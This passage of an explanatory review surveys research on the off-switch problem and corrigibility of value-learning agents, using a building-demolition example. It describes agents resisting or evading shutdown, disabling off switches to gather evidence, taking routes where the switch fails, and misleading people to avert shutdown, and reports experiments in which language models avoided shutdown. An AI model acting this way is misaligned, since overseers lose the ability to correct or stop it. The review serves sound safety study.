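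Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She allows a plan with probability $1/(1+e^{-U_a/\beta})$, where $e$ is now the mathematical constant and a higher $\beta$ means more mistakes. If $\beta$ is 10, she wrongly stops a good demolition 27% of the time but wrongly allows a bad one only 2% of the time. Deferring is worth 6.5 to the agent with a prior of 0.90, so it defers. The agent with a prior of 0.99 expects 7.2 from deferring but 9.5 from clearing the building at once. It refuses to defer because she might stop a good demolition.

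Making the agent as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this. If the person errs 20% of the time, an agent with a prior below 0.5 on $U_1$ won't propose clearing the building, because she might wrongly agree. If the right prior was 0.90, this caution lowers expected utility by 6.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

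### Confidence, stakes and repeated orders

How much human error an agent tolerates also depends on the stakes. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so it is 90% sure that she would like the hotel. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and deferring to an infallible Alice has an expected value of 40.5. If Alice's answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob books without asking.

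The building agent with the same 90% confidence tolerates an error rate of up to 31%, because a bad demolition is much worse than a bad hotel. This limit therefore also depends on the designers' choice of units. If they divide $U_2$ by ten, it falls to about 4%.

Neth points out that listening to people is different from deferring to them. If answers are misleading 2% of the time, Rob loses nothing by listening to Alice, since it can book the hotel whatever she says. The Off-Switch Game was supposed to spare designers from specifying the right reward function, but Neth objects that specifying the right prior is presumably just as hard, and that a robot with a strange prior may ignore people for what it considers good reasons.

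Thorstad (2026) is more optimistic in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. He argues that a request to shut down is strong evidence that continuing could be catastrophic, especially if people can express how worried they are. To show that an agent would resist anyway, you need further assumptions, for example that the agent is badly confused about what people want or doesn't care what they want.

Repeated requests can overcome an overconfident prior. If two people who each err 10% of the time independently tell the building agent to stop, the probability of $U_2$ rises from 1% to 45%, and the agent keeps the building. But this works only if the agent hears both before it starts the demolition.

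Thorstad also reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen language models solved maths problems and learned partway through that requesting another problem would shut them down. Three models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by other researchers, three leading models stopped resisting entirely once their instructions explained how to comply. These models are older than today's frontier models and aren't explicit value learners, but the results fit Thorstad's view that clear requests matter.

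### Carey's result

If $U_2$ is missing from the prior, no number of requests will persuade the agent to stop, since evidence can't raise a probability of zero. The agent is then certain that any order to stop is a mistake, so if there is any chance that the person will give one, it prefers not to let her decide.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a designer error can make a value learner ignore shutdown orders. In Carey's example, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is thus worth 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the agent thinks the risky action is worth 2 or 54.

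The faulty agent takes the risky action regardless of what the person recommends, and ignores an order to shut down on the way. In 5% of cases the agent is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, which reduces the expected total by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9, so the expected total is negative whatever orders the person gives.

Carey notes that an incorrect prior would cause the same problem as a faulty reward function "with trivial modification". The proofs that value learners accept correction assume the agent has the right posterior, which an agent with a faulty reward function or prior lacks.

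He then considers an agent that is hard-coded to obey shutdown orders. The person can now recommend the safe action and shut the agent down if it chooses the risky one, which earns 0.9 on average. But if a faulty agent can reach its goal by a route where the off switch doesn't work, it takes that route. Carey examines two ways of changing the agent's rewards to prevent this:

- Designers can give the agent a large reward for shutting down, but then a correctly programmed agent also shuts down instead of doing its job.
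- They can compensate the agent for whatever it would lose by shutting down. This works if avoiding the switch has a small cost, but fails if it has a small benefit, such as freeing parts that the agent can use for something else.

Testing the agent's model of people first may not help either. Under one proposal, the agent obeys every order during a trial period and acts independently afterwards only if it predicted those orders well. Carey imagines an agent that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. It sees people choose the good action, believes it predicted them perfectly, and takes the bad action once the trial ends. If the good action was shutting down, the agent could ignore shutdown orders forever.

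Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the prior is wrong. The rest of the agent must have no incentive to remove the module and some small incentive to keep it.

### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot in their game can learn about the plan's utility only from the person's decision. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

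For example, the building agent with a prior of 0.90 could disable its switch, watch for a year, and clear the building only if perfect evidence supports $U_1$. This plan is worth 8.1, so it beats deferring to a person now if she errs more than about 7% of the time. Without this plan as an option, the agent tolerated an error rate of up to 31%.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, developed this into a general objection called the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an agent that considers three utility functions equally likely: people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The agent starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer rushes to switch it off. The agent infers that blue paperclips were wrong, which leaves red paperclips and yellow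 staples.

Suppose an agent thinks people want one of two products, each equally likely. If it picks one, or makes half of each, it expects to achieve 50% of the maximum utility. If it accepts shutdown, people will pursue what they want, though less effectively than the agent could. Shutdown is therefore the better choice if people can achieve more than 50% of what the agent could. With a thousand equally likely candidates, people would need to achieve only a little over 0.1%, so it looks easy to get the agent to accept shutdown.

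But the agent can also resist shutdown, observe people to find out which candidate is right, and then pursue it. If this takes little time and the agent is more capable than people, it achieves nearly 100%. The agent therefore has a reason to resist now even if it only expects to learn the answer later.

The agent defers to people because it thinks their choices reflect the right utility function, and it can learn from those choices for the same reason. If designers made it believe that people's choices contained no more information, it would have no reason to defer and would act on its current mean utility.

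### Whether the prior is to blame

Ivan Vendrov replied in an online post that this example depends on giving the true utility function a probability of zero. People don't want a universe full of office supplies in any colour, but the agent considers only utility functions that favour one. If it also considered the utility function people actually have, it would resist only when it had good reason to think shutdown would be worse for them. Vendrov accepted that building an agent with such a prior might be intractably difficult, but considered this a separate problem.

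Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the Off-Switch Game, gives a similar reply in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*. He adds that the agent's final utility function doesn't have to be exactly right. If maximising it gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still do much better than without the agent. This error is small in the sense that people lose little from it. A utility function that is wrong about only one outcome can still be disastrous, as in Cross and colleagues' railway junction example.

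Russell also argues that an agent would treat continued observation like any other plan, announcing it and giving people a chance to object. He adds that an agent certain that observing was harmless might not ask, but that no harm would then follow. Yudkowsky replies that an agent stops investigating when it expects to find no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain, and that it can foresee this and protect itself in advance. He expects that any learning rule people currently know how to write down would end with a mean utility far from what people want.

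Both sides are partly right about the building agent. If it has a prior of 0.90 on $U_1$ and perfect evidence is coming, it may resist shutdown but will eventually make the right decision. If its prior excludes $U_2$, it will ignore the order and demolish the building. However, an overconfident agent won't wait for the evidence even if its prior includes $U_2$. For example, with a prior of 0.99 on $U_1$ and a person who errs 10% of the time, it overrides her and demolishes the building immediately.

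Paul Christiano accepts that the argument is about the prior but thinks it still matters. Many researchers want agents to accept correction because they doubt that anyone can write a learning procedure that converges on the right values. Uncertainty about utility doesn't avoid that problem, because an agent that has learned all it can will act on whatever its procedure concluded. He allows that uncertainty could still be useful if agents will take a long time to reach that stage, or if the science of human behaviour improves fast enough to keep their assumptions adequate.

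A commenter on Vendrov's post asked why anyone with a prior from which human preferences could be learned would put it into a superintelligent agent before updating it. Designers could let a system learn first, inspect the preferences it inferred, and only then give them to a powerful agent. This would avoid the mistakes an agent makes before it has learned much. Cohen and Hutter's suggestion that a mentor choose all the early actions has a similar benefit. But learning first also makes the agent more confident. If its probability for $U_1$ rises from 0.90 to 0.99, it becomes less willing to accept correction, so the inspection has to catch any errors.

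### Recent models of deference

An agent may have good reasons to avoid shutdown even with the right prior. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) assume that the person is perfectly rational and shares a prior with the agent, but that each has some private information. In their example, an agent has code for deleting files, and the person wants the code to run only if it is compatible with her computer. The agent knows whether the code is old or modern, and the person knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely.

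| Operating system | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the agent instead runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information, or the agent less, can make the agent defer less often.

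Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study an agent that learns a person's utility function from her choices. They prove that if she makes mistakes, the agent must represent its uncertainty about her utility to stay under her supervision. Uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient, since the building agent with a prior of 0.99 is uncertain too. Benavoli and colleagues also show that people can seem irrational when choosing between options they can't compare, because they may choose differently next time. An agent that mistakes this inconsistency for error has less reason to defer to them.

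*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) models two agents that share beliefs about what people want and how rational people are. Both agents accept supervision only for some combinations of these beliefs. When the agents are unsure whether their interests conflict, one of them may even become more willing to accept supervision as people become less rational.

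Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy for their toy-block robot works for any prior the robot has, but it assumes that the person knows that prior and that her goal is among those the robot considers.

Other researchers try to make deference independent of the prior. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five utilities. In order of priority, they reward deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. In a single decision, the agent scores +1 for waiting for a person's approval and −1 for acting without it. If the task's utilities lie between −40 and 40, and the other three utilities are left aside, giving deference more than 40 times the weight of the task outweighs any gain from acting alone. Benavoli and colleagues similarly give shutdown orders absolute priority over the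 task.

With these rules, the building agent waits for permission even if $U_2$ is missing from its prior. But it also defers to people who are often wrong. With a correct prior of 0.90 and a person who errs 40% of the time, deferring is worth 3.8 and clearing at once is worth 5. Nayebi proves that people benefit on average if they switch the agent off whenever they expect its plan to be worse than shutdown, and if shutdown itself does no harm on average. The second condition could fail if the building would collapse without the agent's repairs.

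An agent can also leave its off switch alone but make people less likely to use it. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that an agent with a settled goal has an incentive to do this even if the goal is human welfare, since influencing people's decisions need not hurt them. The building agent, for example, might describe its plan in a way that hides what people would lose. Nayebi's truthfulness utility penalises false statements, but a description can mislead without containing any.
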